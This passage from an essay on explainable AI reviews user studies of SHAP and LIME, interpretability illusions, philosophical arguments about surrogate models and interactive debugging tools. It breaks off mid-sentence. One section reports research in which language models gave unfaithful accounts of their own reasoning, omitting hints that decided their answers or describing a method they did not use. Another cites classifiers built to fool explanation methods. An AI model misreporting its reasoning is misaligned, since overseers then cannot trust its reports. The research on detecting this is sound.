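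Professionals also fill in gaps. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, including changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, imitating a common way of filling in missing values. The model learned to treat 38-year-olds as likely high earners, and the chart for age had a spike at 38.

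Only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One participant couldn't explain the spike but decided that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The chart was faithful to the model, which did favour 38-year-olds, but the participant mistook a fault in the data for a fact about income. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, and rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

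Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience and showed about half of them charts with the feature names deliberately rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to matter most. People who saw these charts were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they were not significantly more likely than the others to voice suspicions about the model, the data or the tool, and they considered the model about as ready for deployment. One person who saw the rearranged charts made up a sensible story about why an educated, married person with a full-time job would earn a high income.

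Only 5.6% of participants accurately described the score in the chart for a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many of them mistook it for the model's prediction or the person's actual label. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. However, the survey used static charts, and participants might have found more of the faults if they could have run the model themselves.

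### From sixteen loans to a general rule

A SHAP value describes one prediction, but people usually want to know how the model behaves in general. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, studied how people generalise from one to the other. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with a model's estimate of each borrower's risk of missing a payment. Colours showed the SHAP value of each entry. They could load another 16 requests or edit an imaginary one. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees and used seven features.

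Six participants thought aloud as they worked. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed that another feature, such as gender, had also affected those cases. Some expected a feature to push the risk in the same direction throughout its range, and called the model illogical when a feature did not. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how strongly.

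Chromik and colleagues wanted to know whether participants would overestimate what they had learned. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people think they understand everyday devices until they have to explain how the devices work. The participants in the loan study rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several stages. Forty did so with a supervisor present, and 107 alone online.

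| Stage | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing explanations | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly on average and the online group 2.66. Guessing would have produced 1.86.

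The drop at the end is weak evidence of an illusion. Anyone who gets fewer than three questions out of eight right is likely to lower their rating, and no group took the test without first seeing explanations. The drop after the writing task is better evidence because participants had not yet received any feedback. It was significant only in the supervised group, who spent about 11 minutes writing, while the online group spent about seven. The online participants may not have tried hard enough to notice the gaps in their understanding. The evidence that people overestimated what they knew because they generalised from a few cases comes mainly from the six who thought aloud.

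### A language model's account of its own reasoning

A language model's explanation of its own answer is especially easy to mistake for the actual computation, because it often reads like a list of steps the model took. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two routes at once, which together produce 95. One estimates the sum, and the other works out the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5.

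When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the one, then add the tens. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation is unfaithful because the model didn't use that method. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from texts in which people describe their own method, and learned to do addition separately, by being trained to produce correct answers.

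Nobody could have discovered this by checking the model's answers, because both procedures give 95. Someone who believed the model used the school method would still predict its output correctly, so an explanation can score very well on simulatability and still misdescribe the computation. Anthropic's own account is also simplified, because the researchers traced a more readable replacement network. They tested parts of the result by altering activations in the original model.

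Other language models use methods that people would be unlikely to describe. According to Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, when Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August, it converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It represents these numbers as positions on circles. IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, describes work at MIT in which language models represented numbers as points on a helix and added them by rotating it. Both accounts show that a model's internal method can be very different from a person's, but neither covers how the models explain themselves, so they don't show that the models misreport their methods.

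A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can omit what decided the answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned it. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

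The rest of such a trace may contain sound points about the subject. If those points also influenced the answer, the trace is faithful but partial, and a reader who takes them for the whole cause has wrongly assumed that it is complete. If the model would have given the hinted answer regardless of those points, the trace is unfaithful, even though the text looks the same.

Developers also use language models to put explanations from other methods into plain language. *From Plausible to Actionable* describes this as useful for reaching people without technical training, but warns that the model may leave things out or add causal claims that the original explanation does not support. The resulting paragraph could then be unfaithful even if the SHAP values it describes are correct. The paper also cites evidence that people often find self-explanations persuasive when the model's answer is wrong.

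### Illusions inside the network

Reading a network's activations avoids relying on the model's own account, but researchers can still mistake a simple description for the computation. To find out what a neuron responds to, they often collect the sentences that activate it most strongly and look for a common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) did this with BERT, an early language model from Google, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that a neuron could appear to respond to one concept in one collection of text and to a different concept in another. Each description fitted its own collection, but it was wrong to assume that it applied everywhere.

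Experiments that change the activations can also mislead. In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two inputs and copies part of the activations from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, the researcher concludes that the copied part carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this conclusion can be false.

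For example, a toy network takes a number $x$ and calculates three internal numbers, $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$. Its output is $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. The output depends entirely on $h_3$, since $h_1$ has no effect on it and $h_2$ is always zero.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum $h_1 + h_2$ carries the value of $x$, because the sum is 1 when $x$ is 1 and 5 when $x$ is 5. To test this, the researcher takes the run with $x = 1$ and patches the sum to 5. The patch spreads the increase equally over both numbers, so $h_1$ rises from 1 to 3 and $h_2$ from 0 to 2. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as it would be if $x$ were 5. The result appears to confirm the theory, but the patch has activated a route that the network never uses on its own. Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in a real language model.

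Some methods even find structure in networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain areas that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for a version of BERT with random weights. A simple classifier trained on its activations could predict, better than chance, whether a sentence from a film review was positive. An untrained network's activations still carry some information about the words it receives, and the classifier can learn to use that information even though the network has not.

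Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders on trained language models and on versions with random weights. A language model described what each of an autoencoder's learned patterns responds to, and an automatic score measured how well the description picked out the right words. In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random models. When the researchers fed in random noise instead of consistent representations of words, the scores fell to about chance.

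The patterns in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those in the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words. A high score therefore shows that a description fits a pattern, but not that the model learned or uses that pattern. The score still has some value, since the gap between trained and random networks was larger for the smallest models.

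### Checks a reader can make

Altering the input is the most direct check for anyone who can run the model. The review in the two-word example has only four versions, and trying all of them shows whether the rule is an average, AND or OR. A review with 20 different words has more than a million versions, so the reader has to choose which to try. Deleting words one at a time is not enough, because deleting either word from the OR classifier's review changes nothing, which could suggest that neither word matters. Networks often contain similar backups, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that disabling one component can have no effect because another takes over.

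This check is less reliable for language models. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that removing a comma can change a model's answer, that an unnatural edit can make it refuse to answer, and that some models still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is removed. Since their answers also vary between runs, a reader should compare several natural edits and repeat each one, as Karvonen and colleagues' program CHIVE does. These comparisons can disprove a claim about what affects the output, but they can't reveal the model's method when different methods give the same answers, as with the two ways of adding 36 and 59.

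A reader can check whether a reasoning trace left out an influence by removing the suspected hint from the prompt and asking the model again. If removing the hint repeatedly changes the answer, the hint probably mattered. But this works only for influences the reader thinks of, and the researchers who tested hints knew what to remove because they had planted the hints.

Comparing methods can reveal an interaction that no single method shows. The next table gives each word's score when both words are present. The deletion score is how much the output falls when the reader removes that word. The LIME score is calculated on the assumption that LIME uses all four versions of the review and halves an altered copy's weight for each missing word.

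| Rule | SHAP | Deletion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 |

The methods give different numbers for AND and OR because they measure different things, and every number in the table is correct. So a disagreement may mean that features interact or that one of the explanations is unfaithful, and the reader has to alter the input to find out which. Agreement can also mislead. If LIME gave all four versions equal weight, it would return 0.5 for every rule, just as SHAP does, and the reader still couldn't tell which rule the model uses. Guided Backpropagation also produces pictures similar to an edge detector's, even though the edge detector doesn't use the model at all.

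To avoid generalising too far, readers can write down what they expect the model to do on new cases before they see its outputs. In Chromik and colleagues' study, 85% of the supervised participants and 69% of the online ones said this procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. The new cases need to differ from those the reader inferred the rule from, or the reader will only confirm the rule where it already works. Correct predictions on the new cases show that the rule predicts well over that range, but not whether the model uses it.

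A simple precaution is to ask which statements a partial explanation could confirm or rule out. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating these limits openly in displays, though they did not test whether this would help.

People with access to the model's weights can also run the explanation method on a network of the same design with random weights. If the results look equally good, they are not evidence of anything the model has learned. Clearly better results on the trained network rule out this kind of false finding, but the explanation may still be wrong, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well.

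## Can an explanation that misdescribes the computation still give understanding?

A surrogate model can agree with a neural network on most inputs while calculating its answers in a completely different way. Some critics conclude that it cannot explain the network at all. In a 2021 article on medical AI, Boris Babic and colleagues argued that a surrogate's rationales may have no causal connection to the network's output. They called the benefit "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", because people wrongly believe they understand the network better. Babic and Cohen (2023) called such methods "insincere-by-design".

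Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection, after the human habit of making up respectable reasons for a decision afterwards. Fleisher puts it in what he considers its strongest form:

1. A surrogate does not compute the same function as the model.
2. A surrogate sometimes disagrees with the model's output.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not give a significant degree of understanding.
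4. Therefore, surrogates do not give a significant degree of understanding.

This conclusion is only that the understanding is too slight to be useful, which is more modest than Babic and colleagues' conclusion and easier to defend. Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different and sometimes disagree with the model. People use them because they are simpler, and if one matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model. The dispute is therefore about the third step.

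### Gases and vampire bats

Fleisher replies that scientists often gain understanding from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure $P$ and volume $V$ to its amount $n$ and temperature $T$, with $R$ a constant. It assumes that molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. The van der Waals equation corrects for both. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures less than half a per cent apart. In a quarter-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. Physicists know roughly the range in which the ideal gas law works, and within that range it correctly shows how pressure depends on volume and temperature.

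Other idealisations distort things that matter. Vampire bats share blood with bats that have failed to feed. Biologists explain this with a repeated game between two players, in which helping a partner who will help in return benefits a player over time. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how real bats evolve, but leaving them out makes it possible to see the effect of reciprocity.

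These examples fit Fleisher's account of understanding, in which a person understands why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causal patterns. These patterns are regularities in how changing one thing changes another, and they can have exceptions. Understanding also comes in degrees in this account.

Fleisher argues that LIME's surrogates have the same three benefits as scientific idealisations. They are simple enough to follow. They set the weights of unimportant features to zero, so the user knows to ignore those features. They also focus on small changes to the input, which Fleisher thinks are the changes people can most easily make. If so, a surrogate can differ from the model in both of the ways the objection describes and still provide understanding, so the third step is false.

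The argument holds only if the surrogate predicts the model's output well, since anybody can invent a simple but false description. The patterns it shows must also be real, so that changing a highlighted feature changes the model's output. Finally, users need to know where the simplification applies. A physicist who sees a formula that omits molecular attraction knows that real molecules attract one another. Someone reading a LIME chart has no such background knowledge and may assume that the model never uses a feature missing from the chart.

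Fleisher concedes that current methods often fall short, since LIME and SHAP can identify different features as important and attackers can manipulate both. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), which also supports such methods, cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a neural network's behaviour. Fleisher claims only that nothing rules out success in principle. That claim answers the objection as he states it, but gives no way to tell a good surrogate from a bad one.

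### Sullivan's test

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, offers a way to tell good idealisations from bad ones. Her example of a bad one comes from a Dutch government model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model capped the spread of nitrogen from roads at five kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the cap was later dropped. The gas law is also false, so the problem with the Dutch model can't just be that it included a false assumption.

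SIDEs stands for "separating idealisations from deceptive explanations". It asks questions at four stages:

- **Purpose:** What is the explanation for, and what does somebody need to know about the model for that purpose?
- **Practice:** How does the method simplify the model, and what justifies simplifying it that way?
- **Ideals and rules:** What should the simplification preserve, and what test would show that it does?
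- **Presentation:** Do the people who receive the explanation understand its purpose and limits?

An idealisation succeeds if it meets the standard at every stage and the stages fit together. Sullivan evaluates current methods as minimalist idealisations, a type described by the philosopher Michael Strevens. These idealisations may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law qualifies at low pressure because physicists can add terms for the interactions it leaves out, and those terms are negligible.

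Sullivan suggests several rules for testing whether a surrogate does the same. Let $b$ be the original model and $e$ the surrogate. For a single case, let $X$ be all its features and $I_e$ the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. Two of the rules are

$$\text{map:}\quad b(x) = e(x)\ \text{ for every input } x$$

$$\text{elimination:}\quad b(X - Y) = b(X)\ \text{ for every } Y \subset I_e$$

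The map rule requires the two models to agree on every input. The elimination rule requires the original model's decision to stay the same after removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features. Either rule can be relaxed to hold only with a probability above some threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the map rule. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method agreed with the original model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no direct experimental test of elimination, but she cites two findings as evidence against it. Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the most important feature, and tiny changes to an input can alter an explanation.

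This evidence shows that the methods can fail, but not how often they do. Slack and colleagues designed their classifiers to deceive, so their result is weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. The map rule is also too strict for the gas law to satisfy, since that law fails at high pressure.

In another respect, Sullivan's test is too lenient. In the earlier two-word example, SHAP gives "moving" and "funny" 0.5 each whether the classifier requires both words or only one. SHAP marks neither word as irrelevant, so there is nothing to remove and the explanation passes the elimination rule, even though it doesn't show how the words combine. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* objects more generally to the view behind the rule, arguing that many idealisations can't be confined to irrelevant features.

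Counterfactual methods, which look for a small change to the input that would reverse the decision, fail for a different reason. There are usually many such changes, and choosing which to show is also a simplification, even though supporters say these explanations cannot be false because the original model itself gives the new output. The right choice depends on the purpose. Somebody who wants a different decision next time needs a change they can make, so the method should leave out race and gender. If race made the biggest difference, the advice may still be useful, but it would be deceptive as an explanation of the decision.

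Advice also has to work outside the model. For example, paying off a debt may use up savings that the model counts in the applicant's favour. Sullivan therefore thinks good advice requires a causal model of how the features affect one another, and cites a survey that found most work in this area did not attempt one. She considers one method that works with incomplete causal knowledge a possible success.

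As a remedy, Sullivan suggests using several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. For example, Slack and colleagues' attacks on LIME did not work on SHAP, although their attacks on SHAP did affect LIME. But nobody has a settled rule for combining conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once could overwhelm people without technical training.

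### Páez on understanding without explanation

The philosopher Andrés Páez agrees with the critics that surrogates don't explain. In *Axe the X in XAI*, he argues that researchers should speak of "understandable AI" instead of explainable AI, because a scientific explanation has to be true and surrogates are always partly false. He considers the reply that a complete list of a network's weights would be a true explanation. His best answer is that nobody could relate such a list to the features of the input. He also says that nobody can verify the weights, which is wrong because anyone with the model's files can read them.

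People can understand something without having an explanation of it. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), Páez argued that understanding can rest on falsehoods. An underground map gets distances wrong but helps people find their way, and an engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed. Following the philosopher Catherine Elgin, Páez asks that a surrogate model be "true enough" for its purpose. Its makers must also be open about its limits.

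In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez develops this for surrogates of a whole model that are simple enough for lay people, such as short decision trees. Páez argues that these surrogates fit neither of the two standard kinds of idealisation. Scientists hope to remove the first kind once they have better mathematics or faster computers, but restoring all the missing detail to a surrogate would just reproduce the original model. The second kind, minimalist idealisations, must identify the true causes, whereas many surrogates that rely on different features can fit the same model equally well.

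Neither argument is decisive. Luo and Chua (2026) use examples from physics in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* to argue that the standard account of removing idealisations is too idealised, and that scientists can justify inferences from a model in other ways. Researchers can test competing surrogates by changing the features on which they differ and checking how the original model's output changes. They can run a classifier as often as this requires, whereas biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats.

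Páez judges a surrogate by what people can do with it. In his view, people understand a model if they can say what it would do with different inputs and relate those inputs and outputs to things they recognise in the world. The surrogate must approximate the model reasonably well, and user studies must confirm that people can interpret it. Páez's main example is a decision tree extracted from a complex model that classified patients as at high or low risk of diabetes. The tree was less accurate than the complex model, but people in a user study answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly using the tree than using a list of rules.

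His other two examples are better evidence for Rudin's conclusion, that models should be readable, than for his own. One is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It used only age and past failures to appear in court, and performed as well as a complex model with 64 features. Its creators fitted it to court data, not to the complex model's outputs, so it is a replacement for that model and not a surrogate. The same is true of the other example, a short list of rules for predicting strokes.

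The authors disagree partly because they mean different things by understanding:

| Author | What a person must grasp | What may be false |
|---|---|---|
| Babic and colleagues | The actual reasons behind the output | Nothing about those reasons |
| Fleisher | Usable causal patterns behind a decision | The form of the computation, and influences outside the pattern of interest |
| Sullivan (minimalist test) | The features that made the difference | Only what made no difference |
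| Páez | How to use the model and predict it in other cases | Anything that leaves those abilities intact |

These views differ on Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59, in which it said it carried the one. Believing that account still leads to correct predictions, which meets much of what Páez requires for understanding. Babic and colleagues would call the understanding ersatz. Fleisher's definition also gives a reason to reject it, because carrying the one isn't among the causal patterns that produced the answer.

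### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model gives applicants two points for every £1,000 of income, subtracts one for every £1,000 of debt, and approves loans at 45 points or more. If an applicant's debts exceed £20,000, any income above £32,000 earns no points. Applicants with incomes below £25,000 lose 15 points if they live in certain postcodes. An applicant from one of these postcodes earns £30,000 and owes £25,000. The score is 60 − 25 = 35, so the lender refuses the loan.

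A program then fits a linear surrogate to altered copies of the application, with incomes from £28,000 to £32,000, debts from £22,000 to £28,000 and various postcodes. Neither of the further rules affects any of these copies, so the surrogate fits them perfectly. It adds two points per £1,000 of income, subtracts one per £1,000 of debt, and gives none for postcode. The next table applies it to four applications from the same postcode.

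| Income | Debts | Surrogate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £25,000 | 35, refuse | 35, refuse |
| £30,000 | £15,000 | 45, approve | 45, approve |
| £35,000 | £25,000 | 45, approve | 39, refuse |
| £24,000 | None | 48, approve | 33, refuse |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests judging a surrogate by a chosen set of causal questions. For each question $q$, we measure the gap $D$ between the true answer for the system and the surrogate's answer. So a surrogate can be good for one person's questions and bad for another's.

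The applicant can correctly infer that income and debt led to the refusal and that postcode did not. The surrogate also correctly shows how small changes would affect the score. But an applicant who raises their income to £35,000 in the hope of approval will still be refused, because extra income stops counting at £32,000, which the surrogate doesn't show. A chart of the surrogate's weights should at least state the range it covers.

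The applicant may also want to know whether the refusal was justified. Fleisher says that a justification has to give the true reason for the decision, so he accepts idealised explanations but not ones that name the wrong reason. Even an explanation that gives the true reason doesn't show that debt makes people in the applicant's position likely to default. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation do not together justify a claim about the world. Scientists can use them to form hypotheses, which then need outside evidence. Oh and Jin are writing about science, but the same limit applies to lending.

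Some decisions may require a model that needs no surrogate. In *The Problem of Insincere, Post-Hoc AI Explanations*, Price (2025) says such a model is necessary where procedural justice is at stake, and cites the U.S. Fair Credit Reporting Act as an example of this approach. In medicine, Price is more willing to give up some understanding for better performance.

**The developer** can use the surrogate to form a guess about the model and then test it. The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen argues that such explanations don't let researchers check whether a model's decisions are morally acceptable. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies that LIME and SHAP sometimes make this possible. If the surrogate had given weight to postcode, the developer could have changed the postcode, rerun the model and confirmed the problem. A weight of zero shows only that postcode made no difference near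 this application. To find the postcode rule, the developer would also need to examine applicants with lower incomes. *Put it to the Test* (2025) argues that explanations can provide genuine scientific understanding as part of a research process, but must be testable.

**The auditor** needs to know how the model treats everyone, and can infer very little from one local surrogate. The surrogate here passes Sullivan's elimination rule, because changing the applicant's postcode would not reverse the refusal. Yet the person in the last row of the table has no debts and would get the loan with a different postcode. A surrogate of the whole model, as Páez recommends, might reveal the postcode rule. But if that rule changes only 3% of decisions, a tree could omit it and still agree with the model 97% of the time.

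A dishonest lender could also fool the explanation method by using a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against the artificial copies. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that do this. The auditor should therefore insist on access to the model, take real applications from people at every income level, and change only the postcode.

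## What changes when people can question and correct the model?

An auditor can question a lender's model by changing an applicant's postcode and rerunning the model, and a developer can then correct it by stopping it from using postcode. Most explanations don't let people do either, although many practitioners have said they would like to ask their own questions. Researchers were building systems that allow both well before chatbots could hold a conversation.

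### Editing the reasons

Suppose Alice wants her email program to file messages from her colleague Bob under "sports" when they mention hockey and under "project" when they concern work. She can move one of Bob's hockey messages to the sports folder, but she can't tell the program that she moved it because it mentions hockey, so the program may start filing everything from Bob there.

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, use a similar example to argue that people should be able to edit the reasons themselves. They call this explanatory debugging. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. It works as a loop:

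1. The program predicts a folder for each message. For the message on the screen, it shows which words and folder sizes led to the prediction, and how confident the prediction is.
2. The user adds a word to the program's list, removes one, or drags a bar to make a word count more or less towards a topic.
3. The program immediately sorts the messages again. Arrows show where its confidence rose or fell, and a grey background marks each message whose predicted folder changed.
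4. The user keeps the change or undoes it.

EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how common each word is in each folder and multiplies the estimates for the words in a message. For word $w$ and folder $c$, the estimate is

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x (p_{xc} + F_{xc})}$$

Here $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in messages already filed in that folder, and $p_{wc}$ is the number of imaginary occurrences added to that count. It is normally one, so that a word that has never appeared in the folder does not reduce the product to zero. Dragging a bar upwards increases $p_{wc}$.

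Suppose the classifier tracks ten words, the folders hold equal numbers of messages, and each folder contains 20 occurrences of those words. "Bob" occurs five times in baseball messages and once in hockey messages, while "ice" occurs once in hockey messages and never in baseball messages. For a new message containing both words, the product is 2/30 × 2/30 for hockey and 6/30 × 1/30 for baseball, so the classifier gives baseball a probability of 60%. A user who knows that "ice" points to hockey drags its hockey bar up until $p$ is 5. The hockey product becomes 2/34 × 6/34, and the classifier now gives hockey 61%. As the user filed more messages, their word counts would gradually outweigh this correction, so EluciDebug increases $p$ in proportion.

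The edit works because the bars show numbers that the classifier uses. Changing a weight in a LIME chart would alter only the surrogate, not the network. Kulesza and colleagues therefore chose a classifier they could explain with little simplification. They also started it with only 10 words, after finding that 50 made it no more accurate.

To test the design, they recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version that showed no reasons and only let them file messages. Everyone started with five messages in each folder and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The table gives averages. The F1 score measures a classifier's accuracy from 0 to 1, taking both false alarms and misses into account.

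| | Filing only | Reasons and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Messages filed | 182 | 47 |
| F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 after retraining on every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Mental-model score, out of 24 | 10.4 | 15.8 |

When the classifier used the short list, people who could edit the reasons improved it about twice as much with each action as people who only filed messages. On average, they added 34.5 words and removed 7.4 of the original ten. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the filed messages, the people who had only filed messages got better classifiers, because they had supplied almost four times as many examples. Editing reasons is most useful when examples are scarce, as they would be for Alice.

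The mental-model scores came from a test about an imaginary classifier that had learned from three short messages about swimming and tennis. Participants explained why it would assign each of 12 new messages to a topic. Most of the difference between the groups came from words with no obvious link to either topic. People who had edited reasons scored 6.8 out of 8 on these words, and the others scored 2.8. However, the researchers gave only the editing group a chart of the imaginary classifier's important words, so some of the advantage may have come from reading the chart during the test. Neither group understood that the classifier also favours the larger folder, even though EluciDebug had shown this with every prediction. The editing group scored 1.8 out of 8 on that point.

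The experiment also can't separate the benefit of seeing reasons from the benefit of editing them, because one group could do both and the other could do neither. Separating the two would require a third group that could see the reasons but not edit them.

### Choosing which changes to see

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of giving people control. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of interactive and static displays were often unfair because people who could interact also received more information.

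The 64 participants, all students of technical subjects, had 30 minutes to work out how a classifier used five features labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the outcome. Participants could pick any of ten cases and click a button, as often as they liked, to see ten small changes that would reverse the classifier's decision. One group always got changes generated with the same settings. For another group, the program varied the settings at random. The last group could use sliders to make each feature more or less likely to change, or to exclude it.

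| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases opened plus sets of changes requested | 62.6 | 98.6 | 124.1 |
| Test of understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People given control over the settings explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings, but they did not understand the classifier any better. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating. They excluded features about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

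People with fixed settings rated their understanding highest, although they scored about the same as everyone else. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that these people had an illusion of explanatory depth. Another possibility is that the question was harder for the people with sliders. It asked whether they understood "how the application's algorithm works", and their version had more to understand.

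The study gives good reason to doubt that control helps by itself, but the task gave it little opportunity to help. Average scores were already above seven out of ten, and because the features were unnamed, people could not use their own knowledge, which Chen and colleagues' theorems suggest is the main thing they have to contribute. A doctor with the same sliders could exclude the patient's age, which nobody can change, and look only at changes that a treatment might cause. The participants had no such reason to prefer one setting to another. They also could not correct the classifier, only choose which of its possible changes to look at.

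### Correcting a step in the middle

A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether certain human-defined concepts, such as a bird's wing colour or beak shape, are present in a picture. It then predicts a label from those estimates alone. A person who notices a wrong estimate can correct it and see whether the label changes. In earlier automatic tests, replacing wrong estimates with the true values made the labels more accurate, but nobody had checked whether people's corrections would do the same.

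Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested this with two groups in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology, both consultants and trainees, each looked at ten photographs and judged whether each showed malignant melanoma or a harmless growth. Another 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves, using concepts such as the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. All the doctors and half the players could change a concept with a slider.

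Seven of the doctors made 93 changes in total. Doctors who changed concepts were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who did not. In the blackjack study, people who had changed a concept agreed with the model more often (86.7% compared with 77.1%) but did not choose significantly better moves. Just seeing the concepts seemed to help players choose better moves, although the evidence was weak.

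The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's labels. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model's second stage weighs the concepts differently than a person would. A dermatologist might change "scale" from absent to present and expect this to settle the diagnosis, even though the model gives scale hardly any weight. Only 14 of the doctors' 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Correcting a concept is useful only if the diagnosis depends on it, and a list of concepts doesn't show how much weight the model gives each one.

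About two-thirds of the changes people made in the blackjack task were experiments to see what the model would do, by the researchers' measure. They counted a change as a correction only if the person moved a slider once, to nearly "present" or nearly "absent". Both groups also made fewer changes as they went on, except when the blackjack model had a concept wrong. This would fit with people learning how the model behaved, though Furby and colleagues note that the novelty may also have worn off.

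They also conclude that changing concepts helped doctors trust the model to the right degree. The model was right on 70% of the photographs. Doctors agreed with it 81.8% of the time when they changed nothing, and agreed with its original diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they changed concepts. But doctors probably used the sliders when they already doubted the model, and the photographs they left alone may also have been the ones it classified best. In an experiment, researchers could rule out these explanations by telling doctors which photographs to edit.

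### A model that takes the initiative

More than half of the blackjack players who could change a concept never did. A system that waits for questions is little use to people who don't know what to ask. Kim and colleagues propose that a language model should take some of the initiative, much as a teacher does. They call this agentic interpretability, and it has three parts:

- **Proactive help.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore, in addition to answering questions.
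- **Several turns.** The person and the model build up understanding over a conversation.
- **Mutual mental models.** The model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and the person forms a better picture of the model.

The model's information about the person could be as simple as the earlier conversation, in which the person said they had never studied string theory, or it could be an explicit chart of what they have understood so far. Kim and colleagues argue that without this information, the model would have to guess what the person needs. It might succeed by luck or by explaining everything at length, but this would be inefficient for anything complicated.

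Agentic interpretability relies on the model's cooperation, unlike "inspective" methods, which open up a model and analyse its parts. Most of the proposal's examples are hypothetical. In one, developers talk to a model trained on the whole history of their project, including its failed experiments, and it suggests what they have overlooked. In another, researchers disable or strengthen parts of a network while asking it to explain what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery.

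The proposal has two possible goals, and each needs a different measure. Let $x$ be an input, $M(x)$ the model's output, and $f$ a function that scores some property of the two, such as whether a piece of code works. If the goal is to improve the model, the conversation should lead to a changed model $M'$ for which, on average,

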